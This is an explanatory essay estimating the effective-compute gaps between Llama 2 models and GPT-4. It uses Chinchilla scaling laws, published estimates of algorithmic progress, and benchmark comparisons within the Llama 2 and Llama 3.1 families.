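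The second commenter was right that "Chinchilla efficiency" makes the effective step larger than the raw one, but 1.5 OOM seems too high for Llama 2. That figure would mean that only about 30% of the compute used to train the 7B model was useful, whereas the corrected constants give 54%. The estimate fits Llama 3.1 much better, but Meta hadn't released those models when the commenter wrote.

Some people define "effective compute" as raw compute multiplied by a factor for better methods, without deducting for over-training. By that definition, the Llama 2 step stays at 1 OOM, because Meta used nearly the same methods for both sizes. The table uses the original commenter's definition, which is based on loss.

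### From 70B to GPT-4-class

We can't calculate GPT-4's loss in the same way because OpenAI hasn't published its parameter or token counts. The best available substitute is a hypothetical model trained with the same 2.1e25 FLOP, split optimally between model size and training data. With the corrected constants, that model has about 460 billion parameters and trains on 7.7 trillion tokens.

| Constants | Loss, 7B | Loss, 70B | Loss, ideal model at 2.1e25 FLOP | 7B to 70B (OOM) | 70B to ideal model (OOM) |
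|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 2.06 | 1.96 | 1.90 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Original | 2.01 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.08 | 1.42 |
| Original, rounded | 2.02 | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.01 | 1.45 |

The choice of constants hardly affects the second step, because Llama 2 70B was close to the best split between parameters and training data, so its effective compute is almost the same as its raw compute. The uncertainty about GPT-4's hardware matters more and puts the step between 1.3 and 1.6 OOM. This is near the second commenter's guess of 1.5 and the bottom of the original commenter's range.

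The step from 70B to the GPT-4-class model is larger in compute than the step from 7B to 70B, but it reduces loss by less, 0.065 nats against 0.100. This is partly because it starts closer to E, where less loss is left to remove. The step to the ideal model removes 44% of the loss above E, slightly more than the 40% removed between 7B and 70B. The formula doesn't cover how loss relates to performance on tasks, so it can't show which step would seem larger to a user.

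The ideal model may be a poor stand-in for GPT-4. GPT-4 is probably a mixture-of-experts model, while Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense ones. GPT-4's effective compute would also be lower than these figures if OpenAI over-trained it, and higher if OpenAI used better methods.

### Why the predicted losses aren't real measurements

The losses in the table are what Llama 2 might have scored on the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used, if Meta had also used their methods. A model's loss depends heavily on the text it is predicting. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on GitHub code and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. Gopher scored 0.377 and 1.142 on the same two sets, so changing the text made far more difference than changing the model. Two companies' published losses can be compared only if both used the same text. Losses per token also depend on how a developer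 splits text into tokens, so the Chinchilla and Gopher figures here are per byte.

The best split seems to transfer to other data better than the loss values do, so the estimates in OOM are probably more reliable than the losses. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on code, they found *a* to be 0.50 and 0.53, respectively. The OOM estimates could still change somewhat with the data, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite research showing that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. If Meta's text was better than the text used to fit the formula, the 7B model was even more over-trained than calculated here, and the Llama 2 step is larger than 1.26 OOM.

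The formula also assumes that a model sees most of its text only once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tested the effect of scarce data on small networks that learn to recognise handwritten digits. With few distinct examples, adding parameters eventually made results worse, which the formula rules out. This probably matters little for Llama 2, but it could matter for larger models if developers run short of new text.

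### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

OpenAI could not test many settings for GPT-4 at full size, so it first worked on making small runs a good guide to large ones. It trained smaller models with GPT-4's methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve L = aC^b + c. This curve has the same form as the Chinchilla formula when the developer splits compute optimally between model size and training data, with c in place of E. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

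The test text was OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data, so GPT-4 couldn't have done well by memorising it. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from the HumanEval coding test. Those predictions were mostly accurate too, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

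This is good evidence that loss can keep falling predictably over 4 OOM when a developer keeps the same methods. The step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 is only about 1.4 OOM, a distance that a scaling law could plausibly cover. But the result doesn't show where Llama 2 would lie on OpenAI's curve, or how much of GPT-4's advantage over Llama 2 came from compute. It is also a single success that a company reported about its own product, and other developers may have had failures they didn't publish.

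### Tests of scaling laws since 2025

Recent checks of the Chinchilla results are mostly reassuring. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula. They refitted the law with each set of counts, and the constants and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter changed little. Errors that are proportionally larger for small models had more effect. When they changed every model's count by up to 40 million parameters in either direction, the fitted value of α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. The smallest models have only about 40 million parameters in total.

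Using the same training runs, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law to the models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of 23 larger ones, with an average error of 1.34%. At a loss of 2, that is about 0.03 nats, or roughly a quarter of the loss gap between Llama 2 7B and 70B. A formula that allows more curvature reduced the error to 0.79%. Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen some curvature in their own results but left it for later work.

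Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the web page for one of the open Delphi models, reports a test that extrapolated further from the fitted runs. A pre-registered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. The training run took 1e23 FLOP, and the forecast used 300 times less compute.

The standard Chinchilla formula did much worse on the Delphi family. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted it to 81 small Delphi runs and used it to predict seven larger ones. The predictions missed by 0.149 nats on average, which is more than the predicted gap between Llama 2 7B and 70B. The Delphi team's own forecast missed the same seven runs by only 0.018 nats. So a good record for scaling laws in general doesn't guarantee that a particular formula will work on a new set of models. The predicted gap between two large models could still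 be about right if the formula is wrong by the same amount for both, but we can't assume that.

The assumption that text helps small and large models equally may be part of the problem. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the effects of size and data depend on each other. On one full set of training runs, this law's error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting larger models, and less than half when predicting training on more text. The two errors were almost equal for the most distant predictions. If the benefit of 2 trillion tokens depends on model size, the Llama 2 gap could be larger or smaller than 0.10 nats.

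Predictions also become less certain the further they go beyond the fitted runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of a small error in the exponent grows with this distance, and that a change in data or training method can alter the curve itself. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature review that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models. For the Chinchilla formula, the largest of the nine fixed compute budgets was 3e21 FLOP. Llama 2 70B took 280 times as much, and GPT-4 about 7,000 times. The largest Delphi run used about an eighth of Llama 2 70B's compute, so OpenAI's own report remains the main evidence for prediction at GPT-4's scale.

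## How better methods and data turn raw compute into effective compute

The Chinchilla formula describes models that share one set of methods and one body of text. Developers keep improving both, so a model from 2025 can do more than a model from 2020 that took the same number of FLOP to train. Researchers express the difference as a multiplier:

effective compute = raw compute × efficiency gain

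On a graph of performance against training compute, where each step to the right is a factor of ten, a better method moves the whole curve to the left, so the same performance takes less compute. A 4-fold efficiency gain adds 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) to the raw compute figure, and a 10-fold gain adds 1.

The multiplier only has meaning relative to an older method and at a stated level of performance, and the level can matter a lot. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, close to the best results at the time, it halved about every three weeks, more than ten times as fast.

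The choice between loss and benchmark scores, on which the two LessWrong commenters disagreed, matters too.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text and the loss on standard test texts. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced parameters and tokens with "effective" amounts that grow with the year of publication, Y:

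N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the growth rates that best explain why newer models had lower losses than their size and training text would predict. Since C = 6ND, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7× a year.

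Extending this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of around 22,000×. Raw compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounted for 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude in effective compute growth. But Ho and colleagues never directly observed a gain of even 10,000×, because nobody in 2014 trained models large enough for the comparison.

Later estimates use benchmarks, which have the problem that models soon score near 100% on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting models and tests on one scale. They assumed that

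score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The resulting scale measures the gap between two models even if they are far apart in time and share no benchmark. Comparing capability with training compute gave a gain of 6× a year by the main method, and 10× or 20× by two others.

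In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made another estimate using a simpler method. He chose a level of capability and tracked how much compute models needed to reach it over time, which measures how much less compute others need to catch up with an earlier model. His median estimate was a 16× reduction per year. This kind of estimate often depends on a handful of models and can be very inaccurate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million.

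Anson Ho, who led both studies that bear his name, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026 and called it "pretty shoddy". His personal best guess was 10× a year for all training, including post-training.

| Estimate | Performance measured by | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%); 1.5× to 64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50×, depending on the model family |
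| Scher, 2025 | Capability level | 16×, with an overall guess of 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Personal judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The higher figures are higher partly because they are based on benchmark scores, which include some of the benefit of post-training. Developers training models for the tests may also have raised these figures.

### Differences between laboratories

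The 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers differ, and that they decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If labs with better methods also train on more text, the fit attributes to the text some of the improvement that came from methods, and so underestimates progress in methods. It overestimates that progress if labs with better methods feel less need for more text. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

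Whitfill also roughly estimates the size of the error. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent for training text, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the rate of progress, so a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. With the larger β, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it probably overstates the problem. The preferred formula in the 2024 paper leaves out E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. This makes the exponents smaller, because the formula has to fit the total loss, which falls slowly. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, training a billion-parameter model on 10% more text than 10 billion tokens would lower its total loss by only 0.6%. A formula without E would need an exponent of about 0.06 to produce the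 same drop. Much of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 could therefore arise without any selection bias. Ho and colleagues also report that leaving out E didn't change their halving times.

Differences between labs still matter for the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 four months before Meta released Llama 2, so if methods depended only on the date, Llama 2 would have the better ones. The step would then shrink from 1.4 OOM of raw compute to 1.2 OOM of effective compute if methods improved 3× a year, or to 1.1 OOM at 10× a year. Accounting for methods should probably make the step larger instead, since GPT-4 seems to have a mixture-of-experts design and Llama 2 does not. A yearly rate describes the whole field over a long period, so we can't use it to work out which of two companies had better methods in 2023.

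### Gains that grow with compute

Using a single multiplier also means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing the Transformer, the design behind all the models discussed here, with the LSTM. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it.

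Researchers trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the remaining loss, which fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute. Because the remaining loss falls faster for Transformers, their advantage grows with compute.

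The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to match the loss the Transformer reaches with about 1e15 FLOP. It needed 29 times as much to match the lower loss a Transformer reaches with about 3e16 FLOP. Epoch AI quotes 6.3× and 26× for these ratios, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The fitted exponents imply that each tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

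When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements from a modern Transformer, the scaling exponent barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. Most individual changes cut the compute needed by less than half. Their benefits also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a total of 21.7× over the LSTM, but the measured total was 7.9×.

The size of a step therefore depends on the reference method. Suppose a developer trains two Transformers with the same methods but gives the second ten times the compute. The step is 1 OOM measured in Transformer compute, but 1.4 OOM measured in the compute an LSTM would need, although the developer's methods did not improve. By the same conversion, the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 would grow from 1.4 to 1.9 OOM. One could defend almost any figure in the original commenter's range by choosing an old enough reference. A dense Transformer is the sensible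 reference for measuring what scale adds to models like Llama 2.

In a similar example, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with identical methods. Efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but not at all when they are compared with dense Transformers, which they assume need twice the compute at every size.

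*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replaces the simple product of methods and compute with an extreme alternative, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also grows. If capability works this way, an improvement can't be meaningfully divided into a share from methods and a share from compute.

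Real progress probably lies between this and a fixed multiplier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate that efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it actually did. If compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155×, mostly from the switch to Transformers.

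### Why the extrapolation is weak evidence

The large totals come from extending the fitted curves far beyond the experiments. For 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. This is the product of 352× from the switch to an early Transformer, 3.7× from a better balance of parameters and text, and 2.6× from everything else. Epoch AI mentions a gain of over 20,000× at 1e23 FLOP, from the earlier version.

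According to Epoch AI, the experiments stopped at about 1e18 FLOP, and at less than 1e17 for LSTMs. Reaching 1e23 therefore means extending the LSTM curve by six orders of magnitude, and reaching GPT-4 takes two more. Small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimate over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

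*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says these experiments "show conclusively" that the simple product is wrong. The claim seems right for the comparison of Transformers and LSTMs at small sizes, but it is too strong for the models of 2023, which were all Transformers.

Mixture-of-experts models are more relevant, because GPT-4 is probably one. Gundlach and colleagues use a fixed gain of 2× from earlier research. Forethought cites two other papers in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 1e22 FLOP and the other 20× at 1e20. If one of these gains applied to GPT-4, its design alone would add 0.3 to 1.3 OOM to the step from Llama 2 70B. The upper end is doubtful because it comes from a more refined design published in 2024, after GPT-4's release. But even the low figure would raise the step from 1.4 to 1.7 OOM of effective compute.

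### How much of the gain comes from better data

The usual estimates of "algorithmic progress" count every gain that raw compute doesn't explain, including those from better training text. Ho and colleagues say their model can't separate better text from better use of text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text accounts for most of the progress. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now process their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay specialist companies large sums for more.

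Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections run from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, to the filtered UltraFineWeb. They combined different recipes and collections to train models with up to 1e19 FLOP. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

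At 1e19 FLOP, better text gave a 12.0× gain in effective compute over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7×. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 44×, but the newest recipe and newest text together gave only about 15× (1.57× a year). The two kinds of improvement therefore seem to overlap when measured in compute, although Patel and Han describe their effects on test scores as mostly independent.

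The choice of test favours some kinds of training text. The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. OLMES consists mainly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so training on code and patents probably helps little. A coding benchmark might rank the datasets differently.

Patel and Han also warn that careful selection may matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. In research at 1e20 to 1e22 FLOP cited by Gundlach and colleagues, most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the makers of one newer collection claimed a gain of 10×. So the finding that data matters more than recipes is fairly convincing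 for small models but uncertain for models the size of Llama 2 70B.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, gives a similar split for nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 in 2019. The post's author guesses that this reduction combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better text. Only the methods and the text reduce the FLOP needed, so the gain in the sense used here would be about 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. That is close to Patel and Han's result, but the author claims no expertise and chose the numbers to be plausible.

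Distillation can reduce training compute by much more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't let a developer go beyond the best model available.

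Neither better data nor gains that grow with scale seem to explain all of the progress. Ho's review for Epoch AI notes that models improved a lot in the year before its publication without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains that grow with scale. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Millidge concedes that new methods had begun to contribute more by 2025, especially in reinforcement learning.

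### Gains from reasoning training

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. It seems to have started from GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimated how much extra pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

Its researchers first fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. They then used the curve to find the compute that matched o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the ratio was about 9×. Estimates for other OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sets of mathematics problems varied widely around a central value of roughly 10×, or 1 OOM.

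Part of this gain comes from using more compute after training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text per answer with extended thinking as without it. The Claude results suggest that reasoning training and longer thinking contribute about equally, or roughly 3× each to a total gain of 10×. A user who wants the whole gain has to pay for the longer answers every time.

The gain also depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction, but far better at mathematics. Developers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes it easier to reward good reasoning in training. Since benchmark answers tend to be easy to check, an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain for ordinary work.

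### Two comparisons with OpenAI models

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on the MMLU exam questions. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate a gain in effective compute of 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32× and about 3,000×, or 1.5 to 3.5 OOM.

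The two models used nearly equal raw compute, so raw compute can't explain the difference between them. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of five years of better text, new methods, reasoning training and possibly distillation. It also rests on one exam, and a different exam could give a different rate.

GPT-5 is better than GPT-4.5 and probably took less compute to train. The capability scores below come from Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone*, and the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates from earlier.

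| Model | Capability score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 2.1e25 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 1e25 to 5e25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 6.4e25, or 9e25 to 7e26 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 2.65 | Less than GPT-4.5 |

The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year on this scale. GPT-4.5 gained 0.49 points over GPT-4 with at least about three times the compute. GPT-5 gained another 0.56 points with less compute than GPT-4.5.

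Epoch AI attributes this to how little OpenAI had been spending on post-training. If post-training is 1% of the total cost, tripling it raises the total by only 2%, yet with the new reasoning methods it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a developer could spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, or use the better methods to get the same overall performance with only $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is the same rough estimate as the one for early reasoning models.

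OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were gaining ground. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base. If so, post-training and longer thinking account for the whole 0.88-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5, compared with a gap of 0.49 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the details that would confirm this.

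Like GPT-5, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute (an increase of less than 0.5 OOM). Raw compute alone is therefore a poor explanation for how much better they became. The pattern may not last, because tripling post-training compute adds much more to the total once post-training makes up a large share of it. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

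### Smaller models and the original GPT-4

OpenAI sells GPT-4o mini as a small, cheap model but hasn't published its size. On the same capability scale, it scores 1.66 and the original GPT-4 scores 1.60. That difference equals about six weeks of progress at the usual rate, so the two are best treated as equal overall. Because the score averages over many benchmarks, one model may still be clearly better at a particular task.

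The evidence for open models is narrower because it comes from one exam, MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B matches Llama 2 70B on it, and gpt-oss-20b comfortably beats GPT-3, but GPT-4's score of 86.4% is much harder to reach than either older model's. Even if a small model reached it, that would be little evidence that the model could match GPT-4 at following strict formats or writing code.

Ho and colleagues caution that some modern improvements help only at large scale, so developers may not be able to shrink models without limit by applying all of them.

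## What same-recipe model families show

Better text and methods can improve a model as much as a far larger training run, so we learn little about scale by comparing two unrelated models. A model family is closer to a controlled experiment, because one developer trains several sizes on the same text with nearly the same methods and gives them the same tests. The models differ mainly in their number of parameters, and therefore in compute. We can then divide the gain in test score by the orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute between two sizes.

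Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3.1 (2024) models span a range of training compute that suits the LessWrong exchange well. The smallest took 8.4e22 FLOP to train and the largest took 3.8e25, somewhat more than the estimate for GPT-4.

### Llama 2 from 7B to 70B

Touvron and colleagues tested the Llama 2 models before any post-training and compared the largest with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using scores OpenAI had published. Natural Questions tests recall of facts, and AGIEval is a collection of exams for humans, such as the SAT and the LSAT law school test. MATH has much harder problems than GSM8K, which covers school mathematics, and MBPP, like HumanEval, tests coding. All scores are percentages.

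| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Points per OOM, 7B to 70B | Points per OOM, 70B to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.3 | 54.8 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 23.6 | 12.5 |
| Natural Questions, one example | 22.7 | 28.0 | 33.0 | – | – | 10.3 | – |
| AGIEval (English) | 29.3 | 39.1 | 54.2 | – | – | 24.9 | – |
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 28.7 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 | 42.2 | 25.1 |
| MATH | 2.5 | 3.9 | 13.5 | – | – | 11.0 | – |
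| HumanEval | 12.8 | 18.3 | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 17.1 | 26.5 |
| MBPP | 20.8 | 30.6 | 45.0 | – | – | 24.2 | – |

The last two columns use raw compute, with 1 OOM for the step from 7B to 70B and 1.4 OOM for the step to GPT-4. Only the step from 7B to 70B keeps the recipe fixed. That step is 1.26 OOM in effective compute, which lowers its MMLU gain to about 19 points per OOM.

Every test improved from 7B to 70B, but the gains ranged from 10 to 42 points, so no single figure describes the effect of a tenfold increase in compute (one order of magnitude, or OOM). The rate of improvement also changed with scale. MMLU rose 35 points per OOM between 7B and 13B and 19 points per OOM between 13B and 70B. On MATH, which was nearly impossible for the small models, the rate rose from 5 to 13 points per OOM.

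Odds are a better unit than points for comparing the two steps, because a model that scores 90% can't gain 20 more points. A score of 80% means four right answers for each wrong one, or odds of 4. On MMLU, the odds of a right answer are 0.8 for Llama 2 7B, 2.2 for 70B and 6.4 for GPT-4, so they rise 2.7-fold in the first step and 2.9-fold in the second. On GSM8K they rise 7.7-fold and 8.7-fold. Measured this way, the two steps are similar on these tests, as the LessWrong commenter felt they were. The step to GPT-4 is larger on HumanEval (4.8-fold against 2.9-fold), but GPT-3.5 also beat Llama 2 70B by 18 points there, which suggests that OpenAI's training was better suited to code.

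Averages can also hide large differences in how much scale helps on each task. AGIEval includes three sections of the LSAT, whose questions have five options, so guessing scores 20%. On the logical reasoning section, the 7B model scores 22.4% and the 70B model, with ten times the compute, scores 70.2%. On the analytical reasoning section, which consists of logic puzzles, the extra compute raises the score only from 23.9% to 25.7%.

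### Llama 3.1 from 8B to 405B

Raw compute increases by 0.94 OOM from 8B to 70B and by 0.78 OOM from 70B to 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives scores both before and after post-training. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. In the GPT-4 column, the scores before post-training are OpenAI's from 2023, and the rest are for a later version labelled 0125.

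| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B | GPT-4 | Points per OOM, 8B to 70B | Points per OOM, 70B to 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before post-training* | | | | | | |
| MMLU | 66.7 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 13.4 | 7.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.1 | 53.8 | 61.6 | – | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| AGIEval | 47.8 | 64.6 | 71.6 | – | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K | 57.2 | 83.7 | 89.0 | 92.0 | 28.1 | 6.8 |
| MATH | 20.3 | 41.4 | 53.8 | – | 22.4 | 15.9 |
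| *After post-training* | | | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.3 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 19.2 | 8.8 |
| GPQA | 32.8 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 41.4 | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 11.3 | 2.2 |
| MATH | 51.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| HumanEval | 72.6 | 80.5 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| IFEval | 80.4 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The second step gives fewer points per OOM on every test except HumanEval. That exception may be noise, since HumanEval's 95% confidence intervals extend 5 to 7 points on either side of each score.

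Returns to scale may be falling less than they appear to in the table. The smaller models were more over-trained, so with the corrected Chinchilla constants the two steps come to 1.45 and 1.0 OOM of effective compute. Per OOM, the odds of a right answer on MMLU rise 1.6-fold in the first step and 1.5-fold in the second, which is almost no slowdown. On MATH, they rise 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold. Gains on GSM8K still slow clearly, from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold.

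### How much of GPT-4's lead scale could explain

We can also use the Llama 3.1 family to roughly test the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 8B scores almost the same as Llama 2 70B, with 66.7% against 68.9% on MMLU and 57.2% against 56.8% on GSM8K, and it was trained with nearly the same raw compute. We can therefore compare it with the larger Llama 3.1 models to see how much scores improve when compute grows and the recipe stays fixed.

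A Llama 3.1 model trained with GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25 FLOP would score about 83% on MMLU and 87% on GSM8K, based on interpolation between the 70B and 405B models. Those scores are 17 and 30 points higher than the 8B model's. GPT-4 leads Llama 2 70B by 17.5 points on MMLU and 35 on GSM8K, so scale alone could explain about 95% of the lead on MMLU and 85% on GSM8K.

This favors scale, because moving up from an over-trained 8B model also removes an inefficiency in training compute that Llama 2 70B didn't have. It is fairer to compare steps of similar size in effective compute. The step from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B is 1.45 OOM, almost the same as the 1.41 OOM between Llama 2 70B and an ideally proportioned model with GPT-4's compute. The Llama 3.1 step adds 12.6 points on MMLU and 26.5 on GSM8K, about three quarters of GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 70B on each.

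So scale could account for about 70% to 95% of GPT-4's lead on these two tests, though this doesn't prove that it did. Meta's 2024 recipe may respond to compute differently from OpenAI's 2022 recipe, and the fairer estimate relies on a loss formula in a region where nobody has tested it well. The calculation also doesn't work for coding, because GPT-4's score depends heavily on the version. On HumanEval, it was 67.0% in OpenAI's March 2023 report and 86.6% for version 0125. That difference of about 20 points is more than twice what Meta gained by going from 70B to 405B.

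OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pre-training data, which may have raised its GSM8K score. When Meta experimented with adding the GSM8K training problems near the end of pre-training, its 8B model's score rose by 24.0%, but its 405B model's score hardly changed. A model as capable as GPT-4 therefore probably gained little from the problems, although Llama 2 70B might have gained a lot if it had been trained on them.

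### Following instructions

IFEval is the closest match in the table to the commenter's example of clerical work. It has about 500 instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. Ten times the compute adds only 7 or 8 points between the 8B and 70B models, and almost nothing above 70B.

Differences in training matter far more at this level. Mistral 7B, from another company, scores 57.6% on IFEval, 23 points below the only slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B also beats GPT-3.5 Turbo by 10 points and comes within 4 points of GPT-4. On this benchmark, a good small model in 2024 had nearly closed the gap with GPT-4, which in 2023 had seemed to come from scale.

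IFEval's instructions are simple, though, and larger models may keep a clearer lead on the strict formats discussed earlier.

### How loss becomes a test score

Pre-training reduces a model's average loss, or error in predicting text, and it isn't obvious why this should raise its score in mathematics or law. A lower loss on the correct answer to a question means the model gives that answer a higher probability. But the average covers all kinds of text, most of it nothing like exam questions, so it could fall without any change in the loss on correct answers.

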